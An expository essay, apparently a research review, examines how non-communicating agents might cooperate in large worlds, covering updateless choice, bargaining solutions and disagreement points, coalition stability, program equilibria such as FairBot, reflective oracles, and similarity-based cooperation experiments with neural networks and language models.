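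If Monday's Ann assumes that Tuesday's Ann will press Low, she should press Low too, and Tuesday's Ann can reason the same way. Pressing Low twice is therefore an equilibrium among her time-slices, although it is worth half as much as pressing High twice. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with this structure, in which changing a single act can't turn the inferior plan into the better one. If Ann chooses a policy for both days, she picks High and doesn't have to predict her own acts.

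An equilibrium can also be better than any policy available to a single forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a version of the driver's problem by Itzhak Gilboa, in which two agents are equally likely to act first. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. The forgetful driver can't do this because his time-slices can't take different roles. Two distinct agents could, but they would need to know which of them had which role.

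### When everyone wants the same thing

Slepnev extends the case for choosing policies from one person's time-slices to separate agents. If all the players in a game have the same utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use updateless choice, and doing so gives them the highest expected utility they can get. Suppose they have chosen the combination of policies that is best by their shared values. If one player changes her policy, the new combination can't be better by those values, so nobody gains by changing alone. Slepnev concludes that an agent can act this way on her own account, without assuming that the others run the same program.

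This helps agents who share values but can't communicate, since each can work out the best joint plan and do her part. It explains why the forgetful driver can follow his plan, and why Ann should press High in the original High–Low game. But Ann still has to expect the others to find the same plan. One commenter pointed out that if the others have settled on something else, her part of the best plan may not be her best option. Slepnev agreed that it would be better to say she is justified in assuming the others use updateless choice, and added that he was very unsure about the whole idea.

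Several plans may also be equally good. If Ann and Bob want to press different buttons and don't care who presses which, Ann pressing High is as good as Bob pressing High. Slepnev suggests following the simplest of the best equilibria, but agents who describe their options differently may disagree about which is simplest. The agents also need similar beliefs. If both want only to reduce suffering but disagree about which joint plan would reduce it most, each may carry out part of a different plan.

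The larger limitation is that Slepnev's result is for players who share a utility function, while ECL is meant for agents with different values. Slepnev says his result doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. He would extend it to players with different utility functions if some group of them can guarantee every member of the group the highest payoff possible in the game. This still excludes the prisoner's dilemma, because a player gets the highest payoff in that game by defecting while the other cooperates.

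Moving from acts to policies doesn't avoid this difficulty, and can even create it. When the coin has picked Ann, only one agent has a choice and there is nothing to coordinate. Before the toss, both must choose a policy, and these are their expected payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob's policy is to give | Bob's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's policy is to give** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
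| **Ann's policy is to refuse** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Refusing is better for each of them whatever the other's policy is, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse. An updateless agent who keeps Bob's policy fixed when comparing her own possible policies would therefore refuse. To justify giving, she still needs a connection between their policies, just as she needed one between their acts in the original prisoner's dilemma.

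Slepnev's result would apply if every agent had already made the abstract commitment to serve the same compromise between their values, because they would then in effect share one utility function. But it couldn't show why each agent should make that commitment or which compromise to choose.

### Can updateless agents coordinate with each other?

Demski argues that updateless choice gives different agents no tools for coordinating. An updateless agent settles its policy before it looks at its situation. He compares two such agents to people who write down their decisions at the same time, without seeing each other's. Agents that do update may also have to decide simultaneously, but they can use experience to guess what the others will do. As Demski understands them, most accounts of how agents reach an equilibrium involve learning from repeated play, whether real or imagined. An updateless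 agent ignores what it has learned, so it can't use experience to work out which equilibrium it is in.

An updateless agent can do well against agents that simply respond to its policy. In the game of chicken, it can commit to driving straight and leave the other driver to swerve. But two updateless agents would both want to commit first, which could lead to a commitment race. Each would have to choose a complete policy, which is harder than choosing a single act, and would have less time to do it.

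Demski also argues that the agents may not have a common prior. A single agent can coordinate with itself from behind a veil of ignorance, by setting aside what it knows about its situation, because its possible selves can reasonably be assumed to share one prior. By contrast, different people agree as much as they do largely because they have spent a long time in the same world and learned a lot about it. If they set aside what they have learned, they may no longer agree about what the world could have been like.

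This problem doesn't show up in the coin game because everyone knows the coin is fair. In a large universe, no coin toss decides which agents will be able to help others, so the agents must supply those probabilities themselves. Suppose Ann's prior gives her an 80% chance of being the payer. Even if she is sure that Bob's policy will match hers, giving has an expected value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so she refuses. If Bob thinks the chances are equal and is just as sure that she will match him, he gives. Bob then ends up with the worst result in the table, even though both agents followed updateless decision theory correctly.

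Demski's point about experience is somewhat weaker in ECL than in ordinary games. Agents in ECL never observe distant strangers, so an updateless agent has no record of their past choices to ignore. His point about priors is stronger, because these agents also lack the shared history that brings people's beliefs together. They may still be able to cooperate, since Ann can act on her own *p* and *q* without knowing Bob's. But she needs some basis for those figures, and if she sets aside everything she has learned about how minds reason, she has little reason to think that Bob's policy is connected with hers.

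She could ignore only what she knows about her own position, such as the result of the coin toss, and keep what she knows about reasoning. Demski is sympathetic to part of this. He still thinks being updateless is worthwhile for empirical facts, but not for logical ones, which agents learn by thinking for longer. But he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently, and suspects there is no clean division between them. He suggests that agents might instead learn which veil of ignorance to use, because veils that reflect real possibilities are more likely to match. Agents in different regions could all learn the same laws of physics this way, but would still have to decide which of their other discoveries to ignore.

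## How could agents who cannot talk settle on the same compromise?

Agents who all accept the case for cooperating still have to decide how much to do for one another. In an example Treutlein adapted from one by Stuart Armstrong, Ann has 10 units of some resource in her region of the universe and Bob has 5 in his. Each unit spent on Ann's values adds 1 to her utility in either region. Spending *s* units on Bob's values in a region adds √(2*s*) to his utility, so returns diminish within each region. If Ann and Bob each serve only their own values, she gets 10 and he gets √10, or about 3.16.

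If Ann and Bob each spend an amount *s* on Bob's values and the rest on Ann's, Ann gets 15 − 2*s* and Bob gets 2√(2*s*). When *s* is between 1.25 and 2.5, both do better than if each served only their own values, because the first few units spent on Bob's values in Ann's region do him a lot of good. If *s* is 1.5, Ann gets 12 and Bob gets about 3.46. If it is 2.25, she gets 10.5 and he gets about 4.24. Ann would prefer the first and Bob the second, but neither can make the other an offer. Dependency equilibrium doesn't narrow the choice, because every one of these divisions is an equilibrium by the folk theorem.

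People who can't communicate often choose whatever stands out, such as Grand Central Station for New Yorkers trying to meet. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. Distant civilisations share no landmarks or customs, so a solution would have to stand out to them because of its logic. It would need to be simple, follow from principles that reasoners almost anywhere find plausible, and preferably be among the first that anyone working on the problem discovers.

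### Everyone has to use the same weights

An agent can compromise by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If it counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth *w* units of Ann's, it will spend *w*²/2 units of its resources on Bob's values. A theorem that goes back to Harsanyi shows that any compromise amounts to maximising some weighted sum if it meets two conditions. It must rank risky plans by expected utility, and it must rank one plan at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good for every party. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

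Treutlein adds that the agents have to agree on the weights, at least when their values are separable. The result is Pareto optimal if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum, with a positive weight for everyone, but not if any two use different weights and their options vary smoothly.

Ann and Bob's case shows why. Suppose Ann uses a low weight for Bob's utility and spends 1.25 on his values, while Bob uses a higher one and spends 2.5. If Ann now spent slightly more on Bob's values and Bob spent less by the same amount, Ann's total would stay the same. Bob's would rise, because an extra unit goes further in Ann's region, where his values have received less. With equal weights, they would already have made every exchange of this kind. (Where options come in jumps, slightly different weights may lead to the same acts and waste nothing.)

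Oesterheld had similarly concluded that agents get the full gains only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of utilities. Choosing a compromise then means choosing weights, and requiring them to be impartial doesn't by itself determine them. Utility has no natural unit, so equal weights are not the obvious choice they would otherwise be. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count ten times as much. On the scales used above, a weight of 1 would give Bob only 2, less than he gets with no compromise.

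### Can the utility functions supply the weights?

One way to get a common unit is to normalise, which means rescaling each utility function by some rule before adding them up. Oesterheld suggested rescaling them to have the same variance, a measure of how widely an agent's utility varies across the possible outcomes. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), explains the appeal of this for MSR, an older name for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Little is usually at stake for values that are hard to benefit, and normalising gives them extra weight on the rare occasions when someone can do a lot for them. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have shown, under strong assumptions of ignorance, that equalising variance gives everyone an equal chance of changing which option wins.

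But giving agents an equal say in a decision doesn't guarantee that each of them benefits. In Treutlein's counterexample, Ann can do what is best for her or give up 1 unit of utility to give Bob 3. Bob can do what is best for him or lower his own utility by 1 and Ann's by 3. If all four combinations count as equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so normalising by variance gives them equal weight. Ann should then make her sacrifice, and Bob should do what is best for him. She ends up 1 worse off than if neither had thought about compromise.

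This example is a slightly unfair test of normalisation, since Bob cannot make Ann better off, so no compromise could have helped her. In the resource example, both agents would have preferred plenty of the possible divisions to no compromise, but normalisation still leaves Ann worse off. If every way of splitting the resources counts as equally likely, normalising by variance makes *w* exactly 2.5, and each agent then spends 3.125 units on Bob's values. Bob gets 5, but Ann gets 8.75, when she would have had 10 without any compromise.

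Treutlein requires that every agent can expect to gain from the compromise, because a rational agent who expects to lose won't take part. He thinks this holds even for updateless agents, who can use their prior beliefs to judge whether the compromise is worth joining. A rule based only on the spread of each agent's utilities can't ensure that everyone expects to gain, because it doesn't account for what the agents would get without the compromise.

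### Bargaining with nobody to bargain with

Treutlein therefore turns to bargaining theory, which does take account of it. A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of payoffs that the players could achieve together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if talks fail. This is an odd model for ECL, where there are no talks and nobody can make or reject an offer.

He gives three reasons for using the model anyway. First, cooperating agents must arrive at some compromise, and it is better to choose one explicitly than to have it follow by accident from a normalisation rule. Second, bargaining theorists have worked for decades to find solutions that follow from plausible principles, and a focal point for strangers would need to be such a solution. Third, he sees no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade. When Ann asks what a similar agent would do if she did this or that,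 she is asking much the same question as a trader who considers how the other side would respond.

His preferred candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. Let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be what Ann and Bob get at the disagreement point. Among the achievable payoffs *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> that are at least this good for each of them, the solution is the pair that maximises

(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*x*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

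With more players, the product includes all of their gains. The arbitrary units no longer matter, because multiplying Ann's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, and the same pair still has the largest product. In the resource example, with 10 and √10 as the disagreement point, each agent spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values. Ann gains about 1.31 and Bob about 0.68. Maximising a weighted sum with *w* at about 1.92 would lead to the same choices, so the solution also determines the common weights.

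The product may look arbitrary, but it follows from a short list of conditions:

- The result is Pareto optimal.
- It doesn't depend on the units of utility.
- It doesn't depend on how one labels the players.
- If some of the options that weren't chosen disappear, the choice stays the same.

No other rule satisfies all four, provided everyone can gain something. The solution also appears in models of haggling. If two players take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a chance that the talks break down for good, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero.

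Treutlein argues that if Ann looks for plausible principles and finds those behind the Nash solution, similar agents far away probably will too. He acknowledges that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility, with no game-theoretic proof. He compares the Nash solution with its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. He finds the rival's conditions contrived when there are more than two players, and reports that Google Scholar searches turned up over ten times as many papers on Nash's solution. But Nash published first and is more famous, as Treutlein concedes. Also, papers by economists who have read one another aren't independent evidence of what an alien would find.

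His better argument for the Nash solution uses a case in which two of three players want the same thing. If the three have a surplus of 1 to divide, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and half to the third player's goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, which is the total the two players would get if they wanted different things and each received a third. The Nash result is more natural in a universe where some values have many more adherents than others.

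Economists are still proposing new definitions of a fair compromise. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) rates each outcome for each of two agents by the probability that the agent prefers it to a randomly drawn outcome, then recommends the outcome whose lower rating is highest. This puts the agents' preferences on a common scale without using a disagreement point. But the agents must share a view of how to draw the random outcome, and the mechanism for reaching the compromise needs a third party to run it. Human economists share a literature and still haven't converged on one definition, so it is hard to be confident that unrelated civilisations have.

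Even agents who all adopt the Nash solution need the same inputs. When players don't know each other's types, a version by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, so the agents have to agree about how common each set of values is. They don't have to agree exactly, because the solution changes only gradually as the achievable payoffs and the disagreement point change. Choosing which disagreement point to use is a bigger problem.

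### What happens if there is no deal?

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is the outcome if someone walks out. In ECL it has to be hypothetical, and there is more than one reasonable way to define it. The simplest is to use the Nash equilibrium, in which each agent serves only its own values. This is distinct from the Nash bargaining solution.

John Nash proposed another, the threat point. Each player chooses what they would do if the talks failed, based on how that choice would affect the bargain. Treutlein shows the difference this can make with the following game, in which Ann's payoffs come first. The names of the acts are only labels for his numbers.

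| | Bob helps | Bob is selfish | Bob punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Ann is selfish** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Being selfish is best for each player whatever the other does, so the Nash equilibrium gives both of them 3. If that is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to help, which gives each of them 4. But Bob can threaten to punish Ann, which would lower his payoff by 1 and hers by 6, so the disagreement point becomes −3 for Ann and 2 for Bob. The product of their gains over that point is highest when Ann gains 5.5 and Bob gains 2.75. Bob then gets 4.75, and Ann gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would get without a bargain. To reach these payoffs, Ann always helps and Bob helps only a quarter of the time.

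Treutlein proves that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so requiring one would not protect Ann. He doubts, with good reason, that threats matter here. A threat works when the other side hears and believes it, and agents in ECL can't send one. Treutlein also thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. He hesitates to dismiss threats entirely because his model assumes that bargaining theory is relevant to ECL even though nobody bargains. If it is, its results about threats might be relevant too. He mentions newer work on solutions designed to resist threats but doesn't assess it.

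Agents may fail to settle on the same compromise if they have no agreed way to choose the disagreement point, the payoffs each would get without a deal. Ann and Bob could both apply Nash's formula correctly but start from different disagreement points. Suppose Ann uses 3 for each of them, while Bob uses −3 for Ann and 2 for himself. Ann would always help, expecting a payoff of 4. Bob would help only a quarter of the time, expecting 4.75, and Ann would get 2.5.

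### Partners who would do better without you

A bargaining model also assumes that everyone joins or nobody does. Agents in ECL can cooperate with some and ignore the rest. Ann only has to adopt a rule of helping Bob's values but not Carol's, and take this as evidence that Bob has adopted it too. A division is stable if no group could make all its members better off by splitting off like this.

The Nash bargaining solution isn't always stable. In one of Treutlein's examples, Ann, Bob and Carol get 3 each if they serve only their own values. Ann and Bob can help each other efficiently, and both can help Carol, but Carol can do little for either of them. The Nash solution gives Ann and Bob about 4.33 each and Carol 5.67. Ann and Bob would get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave Carol out. Carol gains the most while contributing nothing because the solution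 depends on what the players could achieve together, not on who achieves it. A stable division does exist in this case, with 5 each for Ann and Bob and 3 for Carol.

Sometimes none exists. In his next example, Carol benefits from what Ann and Bob do when they pursue their separate aims, and loses that benefit when they turn to a goal they share:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each serves only their own values** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
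| **Ann and Bob cooperate without Carol** | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| **All three compromise** | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The compromise is better for all three than no cooperation, but Ann and Bob won't settle for 6 each because they can get 8 each by cooperating without Carol. Carol won't accept less than 15 if she believes she would get that much on her own. No achievable division gives all three what they demand.

The problem is Carol's belief that she would get 15 by dropping out. She would get that only if Ann and Bob then went back to pursuing their separate aims, which they have no reason to do. Treutlein proves that with separable values a stable division always exists if each group is more pessimistic about outsiders. The group has to assume that outsiders form whatever alliances they like and choose, among the efficient compromises within those alliances, the ones worst for the group. This assumption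 excludes threats, so outsiders never harm anyone at their own expense. Carol could then count on only 5, and the division of 8, 8 and 5 is stable.

Treutlein concludes that the Nash equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point, and suggests replacing it with the payoff an agent could secure under this pessimistic assumption. That would restore stability, but Carol would be far worse off than if nobody had ever thought of ECL. Everyone would gain from cooperation only relative to a default that cooperation itself has made worse. His theorem also guarantees only that some stable division exists. There may be many, and he leaves open how to choose among them and what happens when values aren't separable.

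### Norms in place of a formula

Agents who cannot talk may not need to agree on a division. In his account of acausal normalcy, Andrew Critch suggests that civilisations which can't interact should think less about deals with particular partners and more about which norms reasoners everywhere would find acceptable. Each civilisation tries to write down an argument about what beings like itself ought to do, knowing that others are doing the same. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for centuries without describing it that way.

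The norms then determine which compromise the agents choose. A common norm is a natural one to agree on, and it becomes more common as more agents agree on it. His main candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilisation's planet. He expects these to be more widespread than norms about fashion, for example, because boundaries matter to almost any living thing. He also argues that no widespread norm would require a species to stop existing, since most species that exist want to continue existing.

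This is much easier for Ann to use than Nash's formula. She doesn't need a disagreement point or an estimate of how common each set of values is, and she can make a small mistake without throwing off a calculation. A norm against coercion would also give her a reason to ignore the threat point.

But norms like these mostly restrict what agents may interfere with. Agents in ECL already can't enter one another's regions, and they need to know how much of their own resources to spend on one another's values. A norm of respecting boundaries is compatible with *s* at 1.5, at 2.25 and at zero. Critch doesn't argue at length that boundary norms are the ones others would find, and he admits that humans, who presumably could derive them, often break them. A widely shared norm could still settle part of the answer by ruling out some acts and making some defaults more natural than others, but something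 else would have to determine how the gains are divided.

CLR's post describes more modest rules for people who can't calculate an ideal compromise. One such rule is to do a lot for other cooperators' values when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming those values for small gains. Such rules are easy to state and probably occur to many agents, but they are vague and capture only part of the possible gains.

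### What does a mismatch cost?

Simple rules also make it easier for agents to wrongly believe they are following the same one. CLR's post calls this "superrationalizing" and illustrates it with two imaginary groups. Members of the first, who hold popular values, decide that a rough approach is good enough and support whatever benefits many value systems, including their own. Members of the second, who hold unusual values and worry about being overlooked, take special care of small minorities. Each group assumes that everyone else will adopt its rule. But each chose its rule because of its own position, and agents in a different position don't have that reason to adopt it, so neither group gets the help it expects.

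When agents use an explicit formula, how much they lose from a mismatch depends heavily on the game. In the resource example, suppose Ann and Bob each insist on the division they like best among those that benefit both, so that she spends 1.25 on Bob's values and he spends 2.5 on hers. Ann then gains 1.25 and Bob about 0.65, each only about 4% less than under the Nash solution. If Ann instead normalises by variance while Bob uses the Nash solution, little is wasted, but Bob gets nearly all the benefit, with his gain rising to about 1.26 and hers falling from 1.31 to 0.03.

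Even agents who agree on the division can fail to reach it. Treutlein gives a game in which each of two players can split 1 unit of utility between them however they like, including by taking from one to give the other more. The Nash solution gives each player 1 in total, but many pairs of acts produce that result, and the players may choose acts from different pairs. If one player keeps 2 and takes 1 from the other, while the other splits evenly, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. Treutlein thinks such ties are rare in practice, and that an even split by both would stand out as the simplest way to reach the solution.

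Incompatible demands can be far more dangerous when AI systems negotiate directly than when they can't interact. CLR's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* calls incompatible demands in negotiation a "bargaining failure" and warns that they could lead to war between great powers. Agents who can't interact will, at worst, spend resources on strangers and get less in return than they gave up.

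An evidentialist can also allow for a mismatch in advance. If Ann thinks that only a third of the agents who resemble her would pick the same solution, she can work out what the others would probably do and include it in her estimate of her gains. She would need to know how much is typically lost when solutions differ, and which values are less satisfied as a result. Treutlein lists both as open questions, and no later measurement of either is known.

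## Does predicting or simulating each other bring equilibrium back?

If Ann could predict Bob accurately, she wouldn't have to guess which compromise he had chosen. A detailed enough model of him might replace contact. But Bob may be modelling Ann too, and then each prediction depends on the other, which is the same circularity that acausal traders face. Theorists have found several ways to resolve it, mostly by treating the players as computer programs.

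### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to choose for them in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which Ann and Bob choose which programs to submit, so neither can gain by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same.

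The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit it, each gets 2. If only Bob submits it, his program defects and Ann gets at most 1. Even a causal decision theorist in Ann's position should therefore submit it if she expects Bob to, because his program reads hers and so her choice affects what his program does.

To cooperate, the programs have to match exactly. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of them is enough to make both defect. So is writing one as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but those who can't still have to coordinate, now on what code to write instead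 of how to act.

### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that can cooperate with programs that aren't identical to it. It cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how that program would act against it, and copies the move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

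If *e* were zero, Ann's program would start by running Bob's, which would start by running Ann's, and neither would ever finish. With a positive *e*, each run ends the chain with probability *e*, so the chance that the chain continues past *n* runs is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 1%, the chain lasts 100 runs on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going past 1,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Two programs of this kind therefore cooperate with each other.

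To see when they form an equilibrium, note that a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she herself defects. Suppose Bob submits Oesterheld's program, and Ann submits a program that cooperates against it with probability *x*. Her program can't behave well in the simulation and badly in the real game, because it receives the same inputs in both. Then:

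- Bob's program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*
- Ann's expected payoff is 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*] + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*

If *e* is below 1/2, Ann's payoff rises with *x*, so her best choice is to always cooperate, which earns her 2. She can do this by submitting the same program as Bob. If *e* is above 1/2, Bob's program cooperates so often regardless of what hers does that she should always defect.

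Ann also risks very little by submitting this program. If Bob's program always defects, she gets 1 − *e*, which is 0.99 when *e* is 1%, instead of the 1 she would have got by defecting. In the sealed rooms, she gets 0 if she cooperates and Bob doesn't. Reading code helps Ann mainly by letting her cooperate on the condition that Bob does, so she can try to cooperate without being confident that he will.

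The method works less well in larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program of this kind can't safely run more than one simulation. With three players, it would have to simulate both others. Each simulation would then start 2(1 − *e*) further simulations on average, which is more than one whenever *e* is below 1/2, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

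### Proving that the other will cooperate

A program can also reason about the other's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. The best known, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. One might expect two FairBots to defect, since each seems to need the other to go first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

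1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system in which they search can itself prove this "if… then" statement.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

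If Ann submits a program that defects against FairBot, Bob's FairBot can't find a proof that her program cooperates, provided the formal system proves only true statements. FairBot then defects, and Ann gets 1 instead of 2. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

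Ann and Bob don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, essentially because playing against his program is like playing against a copy of oneself. So two people who can't talk, and who independently look for a sensible way to cooperate, may succeed even if they find different ones.

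But programs that always defect also form an equilibrium with each other. More generally, a folk theorem for program games shows that an equilibrium can give the players any achievable payoffs that are better for each of them than the worst the others could impose. Ann and Bob would still have to choose among these equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also concede in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that program equilibrium avoids the question of how an agent should reason. It describes rational players who choose programs, and the programs just follow their code.

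### Predictors who share an oracle

Agents who reason for themselves face a problem that more computing power can't solve. If Rowena and Colin played their coin game as deterministic programs that could predict each other, she would show whatever he showed and he would show the opposite of whatever she showed, which is impossible.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle always answers correctly, except that it may answer at random when the probability is exactly that number. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite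 of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues then imagine causal decision theorists who ask the oracle which of their acts has the higher expected utility. Each agent treats the other players as ordinary parts of the world and doesn't have to assume that they are in equilibrium. The researchers prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. Rowena and Colin, for example, would each show heads half the time. Predicting one another therefore brings back equilibrium, but it doesn't bring cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents would defect.

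Besides providing accurate predictions, the shared oracle puts both players in the same equilibrium, as a public announcement of the equilibrium would. The High–Low game has three equilibria, counting one in which each player presses High with probability 1/3. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. Ann and Bob end up in the same one because they consult the same oracle. If Ann used an oracle that produced the High equilibrium and Bob used one that produced the Low equilibrium, they would press different buttons, even though each oracle would be internally consistent.

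Later work made this more realistic in some ways. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies that a computer can approximate with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Players who use them converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they don't know what game they are in. But they converge by learning from play, and agents in different galaxies can't observe each other's moves.

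### A single number for similarity

Players rarely have full access to each other's code, so Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked whether players could cooperate with much less information. In their model, each player submits a policy that receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are.

Suppose each policy sees a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than the policy's threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*, her policy defects with probability 2*d*, because its threshold is lower and the number it sees is higher. Bob's policy also sees a higher number, so it defects with probability *d*. In the standard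 prisoner's dilemma, Ann gains 2*d* from her own defections and loses 2*d* from Bob's, so she has no reason to change. If each player's cooperation were worth more to the other, raising the payoff of mutual cooperation above 2, she would lose by changing. It is also an equilibrium for both policies to always defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, such policies can support all the outcomes that full access to code can, including some lopsided ones, such as Ann always cooperating while Bob cooperates only two thirds of the time. A second theorem is more useful for agents who need to settle on one compromise. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions. The measure must also treat the players alike, rate copies as most similar and give little information about very different policies. Under these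 conditions, any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other gives both the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The theorem doesn't cover agents with unequal resources, for whom choosing a compromise was hardest.

They also trained neural networks to play a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. When each network only learned to respond to the other, the networks generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

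*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. Cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision.

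Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept based on the probability *b* that the other player makes the same change as oneself. When *b* is 0, the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone changes together, as in Hofstadter's reasoning. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects a payoff of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when *b* is above 1/2, the same threshold that *p* − *q* had to exceed. Below 1/2, only mutual defection is an equilibrium. The concept requires a value for *b* but does not provide one. Two of the models responded to similarity scores that the researchers had generated as random noise, which suggests that agents may cooperate because of a similarity that nobody has measured.

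### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn from experience how similar they are to each other. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions along with everyone else's and can treat its own as evidence about what similar agents do. Most models of learning agents instead treat the agent as separate from the world it predicts.

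In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, care only about the current round, and see each other's moves. Neither knows at first that they are identical. Suppose Ann begins with a 10% credence that Bob is her copy, and otherwise thinks he is an unrelated player. Both start by defecting. Each time Bob's move matches Ann's, she becomes more confident that he is her copy. A copy will match whatever she does next, so *p* − *q* equals her credence that Bob is one. She starts to cooperate when this credence passes 1/2, which happens once an unrelated player would have had less than a 1/9 chance of making the same moves so far. Bob reasons in the same way, so they both start cooperating in the same round and continue from then on. If that chance never falls below 1/9, they defect for ever.

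Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its choice reveals, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that their agents get close to such an equilibrium in repeated games if the agents' initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. A stronger concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires common knowledge of everyone's policies and of a single way to judge what would follow if someone acted differently. Their agents get close to an embedded equilibrium if they all start from the same prior.

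This is some of the best evidence that agents could come to agree about how their choices are connected. But the agents need to see many rounds of play. If Ann never sees what Bob does, her credence that he is a copy stays at 10% and she never cooperates. Even agents who can observe may learn too little. When they don't know how their acts produce rewards, any set of definite policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, because an agent may believe that doing anything else would be disastrous and so never learn otherwise.

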